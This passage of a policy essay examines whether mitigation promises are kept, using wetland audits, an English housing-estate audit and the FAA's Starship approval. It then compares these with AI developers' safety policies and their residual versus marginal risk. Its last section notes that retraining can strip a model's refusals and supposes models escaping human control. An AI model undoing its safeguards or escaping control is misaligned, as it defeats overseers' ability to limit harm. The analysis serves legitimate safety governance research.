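Massachusetts is a rarer case because it has two statewide studies of the same kind of project, about a decade and a half apart. The state requires developers who fill wetlands bordering rivers, lakes and similar waters to create replacements. Brown and Veneman studied projects permitted from 1983 to 1994 and published their results in a 1998 report and a 2001 paper, which is the source of the 43 percent in the table above. The state responded in 2002 with guidelines on designing replacement wetlands. Jackson and colleagues then examined projects permitted from 2004 to 2008 to see whether results had improved.

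Investigators searched 4,718 files in 44 towns and cities, most of them chosen at random, and got permission to examine the sites of 91 completed projects. At 12 of these, the developer had never built the replacement. The investigators worried that owners with something to hide would be harder to reach, so they also looked at other sites from roads and driveways. They found replacements at 25 of the 30 where they could tell. Across both groups, an estimated 86 percent of the replacements had been built.

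Of the 79 replacements they examined closely, 76 had enough wetland plants to qualify as wetland, but only 51 of those also had waterlogged soil or other evidence of sufficient water. The other 25 were, in effect, dry ground covered in wetland plants. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the plants came from commercial seed mixes, which can grow well for several years on a dry site with little competition. At some sites, white pine was already coming up among the sedges.

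This complicates the comparison, because Brown and Veneman had judged wetlands by their plants alone. The table gives the later results both ways, as shares of all the replacements that permits required.

| | 1983–94 permits, judged by plants | 2004–08 permits, judged by plants | 2004–08 permits, judged by plants and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 77% | 86% | 86% |
| Built and a wetland | 67% | 84% | 56% |
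| Also at least 90% of the required size | 46% | 55% | 39% |
| Built, a wetland and up to all state standards | 43% | 37% | 35% |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that success generally rose a little. That seems right for building the replacements, although the samples are so small that chance could explain the difference. The conclusion is doubtful for compliance, because in the only direct comparison, the share meeting state standards fell from 43 to 37 percent. The researchers get an increase, from 29 to 35 percent, by assuming that older plant-covered sites were as likely to be dry as newer ones. Nobody dug the holes needed to check this in the 1990s.

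When Jackson and colleagues added the requirement that a site be as large as its permit specified, overall success fell to 27 percent. This figure measures compliance rather than ecological effectiveness. They did not assess how the new wetlands functioned, but they compared their plants with those of the reference wetlands. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no species in common, most sites scored below 0.2. Some difference is inevitable because most of the sites were three to seven years old, and a forest takes longer than that to grow.

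Poor design was a major cause of failure. A replacement wetland has to be low enough to reach groundwater, and under the 2002 guidelines developers were supposed to find out how deep the water was. Only about one application in ten included that information, without which a contractor has to guess how far to dig.

Jackson and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a project's success and its size, the quality of its application, permit or monitoring, or several other factors. Brown and Veneman had earlier found that projects with more complete plans and permits were more likely to comply. Jackson and colleagues had only 79 to 91 sites in most of their tests, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that a well-written permit will produce a working wetland.

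Having an expert on site may help projects meet state standards. Half of the projects whose permits required an environmental monitor with specified qualifications met all the standards, compared with about 35 percent of projects overall. But the monitors made no difference to whether developers built the replacement or whether it became a wetland. Towns may have required monitors mainly for projects that were likely to do better anyway.

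Certificates of compliance, which developers can request when they finish a project, were a poor guide to conditions on site. Of the 35 certificates in the sample, only 14 went to projects that met both the state standards and their permits. Two went to developers who had not built any replacement wetland. Jackson and colleagues found no case in which an authority had refused a request for a certificate.

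Larger projects did much better. In the main sample, 50 successful replacements provided 3.7 acres of wetland for about 4.2 acres lost, and 2.4 of the 3.7 acres met all the standards. Four big projects, three at airports and one on a highway, destroyed another 9.2 acres and created 13.6, nearly all of what the state had required. They had far more resources and regular monitoring. When Jackson and colleagues included them, the state as a whole appeared to have replaced the wetland it lost. However, the evidence for the large projects comes from monitoring reports rather than the holes and plant counts used at the small ones.

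### Better results in North Carolina

The most favorable of these studies is *Compensatory Stream and Wetland Mitigation in North Carolina* (2013), by Hill, Kulz and colleagues. Between 2007 and 2009 they evaluated 82 wetland projects, which they divided into 205 components, such as four acres of restored floodplain. They estimated a success rate of 74 percent for wetland components across the state and 75 percent for streams.

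Some of that success required little work. In preservation, a developer protects an existing wetland instead of making a new one, and 97 percent of preservation components succeeded. Without them, the wetland success rate falls to 70 percent, or 64 percent when larger sites count for more. Both rates are still well above those in two small studies from 1995, which found success at one of five highway projects and at 10 of 24 projects of various kinds.

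Hill and colleagues defined success as meeting the criteria in each project's approved plan. A typical plan required the soil to stay saturated near the surface for a certain part of the growing season, and 260 planted trees per acre to survive for five years. These criteria included water, unlike many permits in California. But the researchers observed that the criteria often did not show whether a project had achieved its stated goals, such as improving water quality. The 74 percent is therefore a compliance rate, comparable with the 46 percent in California but not with the 19 percent.

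Even that comparison is loose, because a project with three successful components and one failure adds three successes to the North Carolina total, while the California study would count the whole project as falling short. The North Carolina researchers also drew their sample from a database that was still incomplete, and developers who had neglected their mitigation may have been less likely to appear in it. The researchers tried to reduce one obvious bias by making sure that none of the state staff who rated the sites had approved their plans.

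North Carolina may really have been doing better. By then it had a state program that built mitigation projects itself or bought them from contractors, and designers had begun to model water levels before construction. But newer wetlands did worse than older ones. Excluding preservation, 81 percent of the wetland area first monitored between 1998 and 2001 was successful, compared with 50 percent of the area first monitored between 2006 and 2009. Some of the newer sites may have needed more time. Failed wetlands were usually too dry or too wet. Standing water was a particular problem on the coastal plain, which held 97 percent of the sample's wetland acreage, excluding preservation.

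### Missing hedges and bat boxes in England

Compensatory wetlands are difficult to build. *Lost Nature*, an audit by Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite published in December 2024, covered many measures that are much easier, including trees, hedges and boxes for birds and bats. It compared the ecological features that planning permissions required at 42 English housing estates (5,935 houses in total) with what was there in summer 2024. The conditions were legally binding, so the audit tested whether developers meet their legal obligations.

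The researchers found 53 percent of the required features. When they left out trees, the figure fell to 34 percent.

The 2026 guide by Chapman and Tait reverses the first number, stating that 53 percent of features were missing. The full report found that 53 percent were present and 47 percent missing, and Chapman and Tait's 2025 briefing for the Royal Town Planning Institute, *Are developers in England delivering ecological enhancements required by planning permissions?*, gives the same figure. The counts in the full report add up to about 3,373 features present out of 6,280, or 54 percent, and the average across the 42 estates is 53 percent.

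| Feature | Required | Present | Share present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Areas of scrub | 141 | 85.5 | 61% |
| Hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grasslands | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Wet grasslands | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
| Bat boxes | 421 | 107 | 25% |
| Woodland-edge seeding | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| Hedgehog routes | 12 | 2 | 17% |
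| Shelters for hibernating reptiles and amphibians | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Insect boxes | 12 | 0 | 0% |

(The halves are features that the researchers judged partly satisfactory. The report's text gives slightly different counts for a few items.)

Trees made up about three-quarters of the items on the list, which is why removing them changes the result so much. Developers have a commercial reason to plant trees, because buyers notice them, while few buyers will notice a missing log pile for newts. The cheapest measures were among the most neglected, so cost cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that bricklayers often never learn about the bat boxes they are meant to build into walls, because the boxes appear on a separate set of plans.

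The audit did not fully separate whether a feature had been built from whether it was compliant. The researchers counted a dead tree as absent and a sickly one as half present. They also counted a meadow as absent if a contractor had mown it every two weeks, because they often could not tell whether anyone had sown wildflowers. Some of the missing features had therefore once existed. The 53 percent measures what the promises had produced by 2024, but it does not show how much of the fault lies with builders and how much with the landscaping firms that took over.

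The audit also did not measure ecological effectiveness. The researchers counted a bat box and a whole meadow as one item each. An estate with modest plans could score well by delivering very little. Several features counted as present were of doubtful use. Bulrushes had taken over some of the ponds, and one developer had hung its bird boxes upside down. At a pond meant for displaced amphibians, the developer had ignored a request for a fence, and somebody had introduced goldfish, which are predators.

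Chapman and colleagues chose the five planning authorities for their range of regions and habitats and for their complete online records. In each, they chose six to ten finished estates with at least ten houses and permission granted between 2012 and 2020. The sample was not random, so the 53 percent is not a statistical estimate for England. Authorities with complete records may be better than average at enforcement, so the results could be worse nationally. Two people checked 38 of the 42 sites, which makes simple oversights less likely.

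Average results in the five areas ranged from 44 to 64 percent, and the researchers found no significant difference between small and large developers. They take this as evidence of a systemic problem. But individual estates ranged from 0 to 95 percent, though the estate that scored zero had only three promised bat boxes to find. Results varied widely even between estates by the same builder, so something other than the type of company must account for those differences, perhaps the site manager or the landscaping firm.

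The researchers work at the universities of Oxford and Sheffield, but Wild Justice, an environmental campaign group, commissioned and published their report. The report had not been peer reviewed when it came out, according to the University of Oxford's *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features*. *Lost Nature*, Wild Justice's post on the report's reception, claims that developers "largely flout the modest conditions" on their permissions. That goes further than the audit, which found more than half of the features in place and could not always establish who was responsible for the rest. The report does not name the estates, so a developer who disputes the results cannot check them against its own records.

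Chapman and Tait think weak enforcement is the main reason for the missing features. Councils have cut their planning budgets, and most enforcement teams only respond to complaints. Their inference is reasonable and fits the earlier argument about incentives, but the audit did not compare councils that enforce ecological conditions with those that do not. Maidstone, in Kent, could be a useful comparison. It employs an officer to check landscaping on new estates, and by late 2024 he was starting his first prosecutions, over dozens of dead trees that a developer had refused to replace.

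More field evidence may follow. *Lost Nature*, a page from the planning institute RTPI, describes a continuation of the research from March 2025 that will compare the ecological effects of planning policies in England and Scotland. The guide for residents could also lead to many more audits, though residents will probably choose estates that already look neglected.

### Wetlands and housing estates as stand-ins for mitigated FONSIs

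None of these researchers chose their sites from a list of mitigated FONSIs. The California and North Carolina projects are the most similar to mitigated FONSI projects, because most needed Corps permits, which often involve an EA. The Massachusetts projects are less similar, because they needed approval under a state law and most of the replacement wetlands were smaller than 5,000 square feet, about a ninth of an acre. A federal agency might well have found the effects of such a project insignificant without any mitigation.

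The wetland studies probably give too pessimistic a picture of a FONSI that relies on avoidance, because more can go wrong with a replacement wetland than with a measure that avoids harm. They are much more relevant to a FONSI that relies on creating habitat. They have little bearing on promises about project operations, such as closing a road during the fawning season, because an auditor who arrives in August cannot tell whether anyone shut the gates in June.

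The English conditions cover a wider range of measures, but many were meant to improve an estate for wildlife rather than offset a particular harm. English permissions also don't depend on a finding of no significant harm, so a missing hedgehog route doesn't make an official conclusion false the way a missing culvert might. The audit is better evidence for the narrower claim that developers often leave out simple, legally binding measures when nobody is likely to check.

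In the earlier illustration, a measure removes 80 percent of a harm, and at least 87.5 percent of applicants must carry it out to keep the average effect below the threshold. In Massachusetts, 86 percent of developers built a replacement, just short of that share. But only 56 percent of the required replacements became wetlands. If the others did no good at all, the average effect in the illustration would be about 56, well above the significance threshold of 30. An inspector who checked only that the work had been done would have missed most of the failures.

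These findings may also be out of date, because nearly all the wetland projects studied received their permits before the 2008 rule. Newer projects may comply more often, but whether they also work better depends on what the standards measure. If a plan requires counting plants but not checking the water, a dry field could still meet its standards.

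## One project followed from promise to operation: Starship at Boca Chica

The wetland and housing audits started from finished sites and compared them with what developers had promised. A mitigated FONSI can also be followed forward from the time it is issued. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, issued one in June 2022 for Starship, a reusable rocket nearly 400 feet tall that SpaceX tests at Boca Chica, on the Texas coast. Lawsuits, penalties and later reviews have since produced an unusually detailed record of the project.

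One case cannot show how often promises fail, and this one is far from typical. SpaceX has more reason than most developers to keep its word, because several regulators and many reporters watch it and it keeps returning to the FAA for new approvals. But the effects of an experimental rocket are much harder to forecast than those of a culvert. Nobody can compare the results with those of an EIS, because the FAA never wrote one for Starship's orbital launches. Still, a case history can show how a failure at one step leads to trouble at the next, which surveys of many sites tend to miss.

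### What the FAA relied on in 2022

SpaceX originally chose Boca Chica for its smaller Falcon rockets, and the FAA wrote an EIS for that project in 2014. Around 2019, the company switched the site to Starship. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration*, an FAA employee wrote in June 2020 that the agency planned a new EIS, and a Fish and Wildlife Service employee recommended one the same month. The FAA instead let SpaceX draft an EA under FAA supervision, as the agency's rules allowed.

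The assessment concluded that the launches would have a significant impact without mitigation. The court's opinion reports this for the launches as a whole and does not say which effects would have crossed the threshold on their own. It does describe the four that later led to a lawsuit:

- Bright lights could draw newly hatched sea turtles, including the highly endangered Kemp's ridley, into the dunes instead of the sea.
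- Noise could disturb wildlife, including piping plovers, small shorebirds that winter at Boca Chica. It could also injure people and damage buildings.
- Explosions, which the FAA calls anomalies, could scatter debris over the algal flats where plovers feed, and crews retrieving the debris could damage the flats further.
- Each test or launch would close the road to a public beach.

The FAA relied on about 75 measures to reduce the effects to a less-than-significant level. The table gives examples, most of them in the form the FAA carried forward in its 2025 *Mitigated Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision*.

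| Measure | Who carries it out | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|
| Shield or switch off lights visible from the beach | SpaceX, with weekly inspections by a biologist in turtle season | FAA, and the Fish and Wildlife Service once a year |
| Survey birds and vegetation before and after launches | A biologist under contract to SpaceX | Fish and Wildlife Service |
| Collect turtle eggs and release the hatchlings | Sea Turtle Inc., a nonprofit that SpaceX supplies with equipment | Fish and Wildlife Service, through SpaceX |
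| Restore damaged algal flats | Researchers and contractors paid by SpaceX | Texas Parks and Wildlife Department |
| Handle launch-pad water under state and local rules | SpaceX | Texas Commission on Environmental Quality |

This FONSI did well on the first step in the chain, making the promise binding. SpaceX's launch license included the lighting plan as a condition and limited road closures to 500 hours a year for operations and 300 for dealing with explosions. The Fish and Wildlife Service also required the FAA to include all the service's terms in the license.

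The egg collection is an exception. The court called it the central feature of the sea turtle plan, but the nonprofit Sea Turtle Inc. was already doing the work, and the FAA licenses SpaceX, not Sea Turtle Inc. If volunteers ran short, the FAA would have no obvious way to make the collection continue.

Other measures would hardly affect the finding if they failed. SpaceX agreed to give $5,000 a year to an adopt-an-ocelot program, although nobody had seen one of these endangered wild cats near Boca Chica since 1998. When the FAA announced the approval, it emphasized that SpaceX would have to take "over 75 actions", a count that gives the ocelot donation the same weight as the limit on closures.

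### A destroyed pad and a missing permit

SpaceX first launched the full Starship in April 2023. The launch destroyed the pad, according to TweakTown's *SpaceX fires back at explosive CNBC story claiming it's polluting water systems*, and the rocket exploded shortly after takeoff. The Texas Tribune reported that debris rained over nearby animal habitats. Popular Science's *SpaceX accused of dumping polluted Starship wastewater in Texas for years* adds that a fire burned 3.5 acres of a state park and that the pad had no deluge system, which sprays water during a launch to absorb heat and sound.

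Little of this was a broken promise. The 2022 measures set out how SpaceX should handle any deluge water but did not require a deluge system. The FAA had also expected some explosions. The assessment mapped where debris would probably fall, based on earlier explosions, and the measures covered cleanup.

It seems to have overlooked dust from the pad. After the launch, someone complained to the state about the dust's health effects. The measures carried over from 2022 control dust by watering soil and limiting engine idling, which is suitable for a construction site but would not help when a launch pad disintegrates. The FAA later said that a reinforced pad with a steel plate and a deluge system had suppressed dust and debris at subsequent launches.

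SpaceX first tested the deluge system fully on July 28, 2023, using about 114,000 gallons of water, of which some 45,300 ran into the surrounding wetlands. This water counts as industrial wastewater under the Clean Water Act, and SpaceX had no permit to discharge it. EPA's *Complaint, Consent Agreement and Final Order* (2025) lists seven deluge discharges between July 2023 and June 2024, totaling roughly 262,000 gallons. EPA notified SpaceX of the violations on March 13, 2024, and the company used the system again the next day for its third launch, according to AviationPros' *SpaceX Fined $3,750 for Breaking Clean Water Laws in South Texas*. SpaceX applied for a permit on July 1, 2024, eleven months after the first test, and the state granted it in February 2025.

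The clearest broken promise in the record concerns deluge water. The 2022 measures required SpaceX to manage this water according to state and local water-quality requirements, and they listed discharge permits as an example.

SpaceX neither admitted nor denied EPA's factual allegations. In a post quoted by CNBC (2024), the company said it had explicitly asked EPA and the state whether it needed to stop using the system, and they had said operations could continue. Neither regulator answered CNBC's questions about this. SpaceX also says state staff were on site for the first tests. If both statements are right, the regulators share the blame, because they knew about the discharges and let them go on.

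Port Isabel-South Padre Press' *TCEQ releases findings of SpaceX Investigation* (2024) reports that the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality did not review the company's compliance until July 25, 2024, eleven months after the first complaint. The local paper and CNBC describe an in-house review of records, while AviationPros describes a site visit. The agency found four discharges without a permit between March and July 2024, and the state imposed a $3,750 penalty.

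EPA's penalty was $148,378, or about $18,500 for each of the eight discharges in its order. The order also covers a spill of 36,000 gallons of liquid oxygen in July 2022, a month after the FONSI. Delay probably worried SpaceX more than the penalty did. The FAA postponed public meetings because of the water violations, and San Antonio Current's *Federal government fines Elon Musk's SpaceX $148,000 over environmental issues* reports that the company called the federal delays to its fifth flight "unreasonable and exasperating." That fits the earlier argument about incentives, since SpaceX still needed the FAA's approval.

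The state also let SpaceX keep discharging water for 300 days while the company waited for a permit. Local groups sued over that decision (SEJ, *Groups Sue TCEQ For Allowing SpaceX To Discharge Water Without A Permit*). One of them, the South Texas Environmental Justice Network (2025), called the state's order a "mere slap on the hand" and reported that its members had seen the land and water next to the site deteriorate.

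Whether the discharges did much harm is less clear. The FAA says that water samples from 2024 confirmed there were no adverse environmental risks. According to TCEQ's *Executive Director's Response to Hearing Requests*, two basins capture deluge water for reuse, and the discharge is the excess that escapes them. Still, a permit would have set limits and required sampling from the start, which would have made any harm easier to judge. The FAA also didn't write its addendum on how the deluge system might affect protected species until October 2023, by which time SpaceX had used the system at least three times.

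### What the monitoring has found

By the FAA's account, several of its other forecasts have proved accurate. Vibration monitoring found no structural damage to key historic sites. Vegetation near the pad recovers within one or two growing seasons, and the improved pad has reduced the spread of debris. The FAA acknowledges that launches have caused fires but compares them to prescribed burns and says nobody observed significant wildlife deaths. Much of this evidence comes from SpaceX or contractors it pays, under plans that the agencies reviewed.

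By 2025 the FAA had also reported that the engines' thrust throws gravel at least 0.3 miles, far enough to damage the eggs of shorebirds nesting nearby. It had not described this danger before, though the 2022 assessment considered whether sonic booms might harm birds' eggs and cited research that a boom cannot physically crack one. No measure in 2022 dealt with gravel, so nobody had broken a promise. SpaceX agreed to run field experiments on how far the gravel travels, look for nests with drones before launches in the breeding season, and investigate ways to shelter them.

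The FAA also raised its forecast of sonic booms. In 2022 it expected Starship landings to produce at most 2.2 pounds of pressure per square foot, with the strongest booms offshore. In 2025 it expected up to 4 pounds, and the affected area included the southern end of South Padre Island, a populated barrier island.

The evidence on piping plovers remains unsettled. The FAA had two studies in 2022. SWCA Environmental Consultants analyzed bird surveys from 2014 to 2021 and found little or no evidence of a trend. The other study found that plovers declined in 2019 and 2020, when launch operations were frequent, and concluded that effects associated with launches were the main factor limiting the population. The FAA discounted that study because of problems with its methods. SWCA itself wrote one of the critiques in the FAA's files, though that does not make the critique wrong.

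Three years later, the Fish and Wildlife Service told SpaceX to collect better data so that analysts could identify trends in the plover counts and their causes. It also wanted to know how plovers move in response to launches. So the original monitoring had established whether birds were present but could not reliably show whether the measures were protecting them.

Restoring the algal flats has been slow. In September 2021 SpaceX signed an agreement with the Texas Parks and Wildlife Department, which owns some of the flats, and the department added details in May 2022. SpaceX must pay for researchers to develop a method, test it on at least five acres damaged by debris from an earlier prototype, and keep trying until 20 acres are restored. The department can waive this if restoration would do more harm than good. In 2025 the FAA listed research with Texas A&M University among the measures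 under way and mentioned no restored acreage. Most of the deadlines run from earlier steps, such as finishing the study, so the work is hard to call overdue even if the flats stay damaged for years.

Outsiders have trouble checking most of this. SpaceX sends lighting inspections to the FAA and an annual wildlife report to the Fish and Wildlife Service, but the conditions do not require either agency to publish them. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the FAA's summaries, which do not go through the 75 measures one by one. For example, the FAA's 2025 decision repeats the current road closure limits of 500 and 300 hours but does not give the number of hours SpaceX has used since 2022. In 2019 the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded more than 1,000 hours of closures, although the licenses in force allowed 180.

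### The ruling of September 2025

Four environmental nonprofits and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas sued the FAA in May 2023, shortly after the first launch. They argued that the agency should have written an EIS. On September 15, 2025, Judge Carl Nichols upheld the 2022 assessment and FONSI.

The plaintiffs argued that the deference in *Seven County* covers only how much detail goes into an EIS, not whether an agency needs to write one. Nichols disagreed. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had described deference as the central principle in NEPA cases generally, and that the federal appeals court in Washington had already applied it to an EA. He also found no evidence that the FAA had simply accepted SpaceX's claims. Both wildlife agencies that had criticized the plan early on had accepted the FAA's findings once they saw the mitigation.

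The plaintiffs' best argument concerned explosions, and Nichols conceded a good deal of it. The assessment estimated that 10 percent of static-fire tests, in which the engines run while the rocket stays on the ground, would end in an anomaly, but it gave little support for that number and did not estimate a failure rate for launches. The agreement described the method for restoring algal flats as "as yet unproven." In a filing that July, the plaintiffs had argued that the FAA knew the restoration plans were inadequate (Foretek 2025, *Enviro Groups Slam FAA For SpaceX Review Shortcuts*).

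Nichols upheld the finding anyway, mainly because of the agreement with the state. The agreement required SpaceX to monitor and adjust its restoration attempts and, if they all failed, to negotiate "in good faith" over other compensation. This resembles Karkkainen's contingent FONSI, since the promise continues after approval. But the agreement sets no fixed trigger or amount, and a promise to negotiate is a weak fallback. Nichols was more willing than the Ninth Circuit had been in the Glacier Bay case to let an agency learn as it went, at least with the landowner's consent.

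He also accepted a promise to repair any damage caused by noise. The assessment cited a rule of thumb that about one household in 1,000 files a damage claim at 111 decibels, and one in 100 at 120 decibels. Parts of nearby towns fall within those ranges. The FAA regarded these thresholds as very conservative and expected any damage to be minor. SpaceX must also carry up to $500 million in insurance per launch. Insurance is a reasonable remedy for broken windows, but it would not restore a lost plover colony.

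The reasoning about road closures is the most relevant to mitigated FONSIs in general. The plaintiffs said the FAA had no reason to believe SpaceX's estimate of 800 hours of closures a year, given the company's record. Nichols answered that 800 hours was a binding condition of the license and that exceeding it substantially might require a new review. He treated the condition itself as enough reason to expect compliance. This makes legal sense, since an agency could hardly approve anything if courts assumed that applicants would break the law, but it is less reliable as a prediction. By the time he ruled, SpaceX had paid a penalty for ignoring a different requirement that the same FONSI relied on. The penalty had no bearing on the only question before him, which was whether the FAA acted reasonably in 2022.

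The judge decided only one of the lawsuit's three theories, although The Texas Tribune reported that he had dismissed the suit. The other two concern what the FAA did after the 2022 assessment, so deciding them could involve more of the events since then. Jared Margolis, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Tribune that wildlife would keep suffering as long as the government gave SpaceX "a blank check."

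Nichols also did not decide SpaceX's argument that the law on commercial launches bars the FAA from denying a license on environmental grounds. If SpaceX is right, even an EIS that predicted severe damage could not have stopped the launches, though it could have informed the public and the agencies that negotiated the mitigation.

The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Center for Biological Diversity v. Federal Aviation Administration* listed no appeal as of May 2026. That may be only because the losing side normally has to wait for a final judgment on all claims before it can appeal.

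### Approving more launches

Meanwhile, in 2025, the FAA issued a second mitigated FONSI, which allows up to 25 launches a year of the full rocket instead of five, and up to 50 landings. The agency received 12,303 comments on the draft.

In this review, the FAA did use evidence about the first set of measures. It cited the vibration, vegetation and water results, and it added measures for the gravel. It also acknowledged the water violations and responded with new duties. SpaceX must send the FAA its deluge monitoring data within 45 days of sampling, and it must report any regulator's allegation of an environmental violation within 15 days, or sooner in some cases. Every year, a responsible official must certify under penalty of perjury that the company complies with environmental law. These duties address a real weakness in the FAA's oversight, its dependence on other agencies to find most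 violations.

The FAA used that history less rigorously when judging its new forecast. It concluded that water resources would suffer no significant impact because of "the continued implementation of mitigation measures", though the same section described enforcement over a measure SpaceX had not followed. It did not say how likely SpaceX was to follow the rest. It also predicted that the risk of explosions would be lower than the 2022 assessment had described, because the rocket would become more reliable with practice. That may well happen, but the 2022 assessment gave no launch failure rate to check the prediction against.

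The FAA also determined that the expanded program was likely to adversely affect some endangered species. This is consistent with the FONSI, because harm to a few animals can count as an adverse effect under the Endangered Species Act. But it makes the measures for plovers and turtles more important, and the Fish and Wildlife Service wanted the plover monitoring, among other things, improved.

In 2026 the FAA approved new flight paths and Starship's return from orbit to land at Boca Chica. FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* deals mostly with airspace closures, which the FAA expects to delay flights by about 40 minutes on average and by up to two hours. The FAA did not call this finding "mitigated". FAA's *Final Tiered Environmental Assessment for Updates to Airspace Closures* (2026) did not analyze wildlife in detail, and the decision relied on the reviews from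 2022 and 2025 instead. The new approval therefore still depends on the lighting plan, the egg collection and the unproven restoration of the flats, but the FAA did not report on how well these measures were working when it granted the approval.

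## How AI developers use safeguards to conclude that risk is low

The FAA approved Starship because it expected some 75 measures to keep the harm below the level of significance. AI developers reason similarly when they release a model (the trained system behind a product such as a chatbot) that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They test what the model can do, add safeguards such as filters and account monitoring, and conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable.

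Developers set out these steps in their own safety policies. They drew partly on practices in nuclear energy, finance and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The comparison with a mitigated FONSI is inferred from the order of the steps and doesn't imply that developers copied them from environmental law.

### Two routes to a release

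Under most of these policies, the developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or release it.

A model can therefore qualify for release in two ways, both stated in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place. The first route resembles an ordinary FONSI and the second a mitigated one.

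Until 2025, developers relied on the first route. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that OpenAI had so far considered its models safe because of their limitations. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critic's account, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each announced between May and August 2025 that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but argued that their safeguards made these models safe enough.

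A developer may take the second route without knowing whether it has to. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming hard to rule out another threshold, for automating AI research, without more subjective judgment than it would like. Adding safeguards early is sensible, but it can leave the public with a poor idea of how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed. The marsh road had the same problem when the county's engineers included the culverts in their first plans and nobody wrote about the 120 acres.

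Developers can safeguard a model by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, training it to refuse certain requests, running separate programs called classifiers that block harmful exchanges, or limiting who may use it. The Frontier Model Forum describes weaknesses in several of these safeguards. For instance, someone who can retrain a model may undo its refusals with a few dozen examples, so developers usually combine several safeguards.

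### What the policies require

OpenAI's framework sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

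The weak point is the vague word "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. "Significant" is also vague, but federal courts have spent decades deciding what evidence an agency needs before it can call an effect insignificant.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make an argument about risk, instead of prescribing a fixed list of controls. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

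Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that analyzes "remaining absolute risk" after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. This part of the policy is less like a FONSI than OpenAI's test is, because it lets the company admit that a risk is significant and go ahead anyway. Rawlins criticized FONSIs for ruling out that kind of candor.

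Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its September 2025 framework states that certain measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The framework also allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. That provision depends little on how well DeepMind's own safeguards work.

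### Residual risk and marginal risk

A developer that calls a model's risk low may mean its residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards, or its marginal risk, which is what the model adds to a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the tools available in some past year, or a competitor's model.

Suppose a new model without safeguards would help attackers carry out ten serious cyberattacks a year, and safeguards would prevent nine of them. The residual risk is one attack a year. If no comparable model exists, the marginal risk is also one attack a year.

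Suppose a competitor already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and attackers use it to carry out ten attacks a year. If the developer also releases its model without safeguards, half the attackers might switch to it, but the total could stay at ten. The developer could then claim that its unprotected model has a marginal risk of zero, even though the model helps with five attacks a year.

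A developer has to test its own safeguards to show that residual risk is low, but to show that marginal risk is low relative to a competitor's model, it has to know how capable and well protected that model is and how attackers choose between the two.

A FONSI for the marsh road compares the marsh's condition if the road is built with its condition if it isn't. A competitor baseline is closer to the county arguing that its road needs no culverts because another county's road has already dried out the marsh. This argument has some merit if the damage is permanent. But the other county might later install culverts, and the second road would then keep the marsh dry. Similarly, a competitor might improve its safeguards, or be made to by a government, and a second model without safeguards would then cause attacks that the competitor's model no longer did.

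Some thresholds use a fixed baseline so that a competitor's recent release cannot make a dangerous ability look ordinary. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools. Under Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. A very capable model might therefore never cross the threshold if others like it already existed.

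### How a competitor's weak safeguards become the baseline

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit. They found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though Microsoft's and Amazon's references were faint.

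OpenAI's clause, among the clearest, lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The case for such clauses is that safeguards take time and money and may prevent little harm if attackers can use other models instead. Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the strongest models.

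Williams and colleagues answer that the total risk stays the same only under conditions that often don't hold. Attackers have to know that the unprotected model exists and be able to switch to it easily. The two models must also be no more useful together than apart, which is unlikely because they may have different strengths. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second one with the same fault exposes more people to it. And if each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2 percent.

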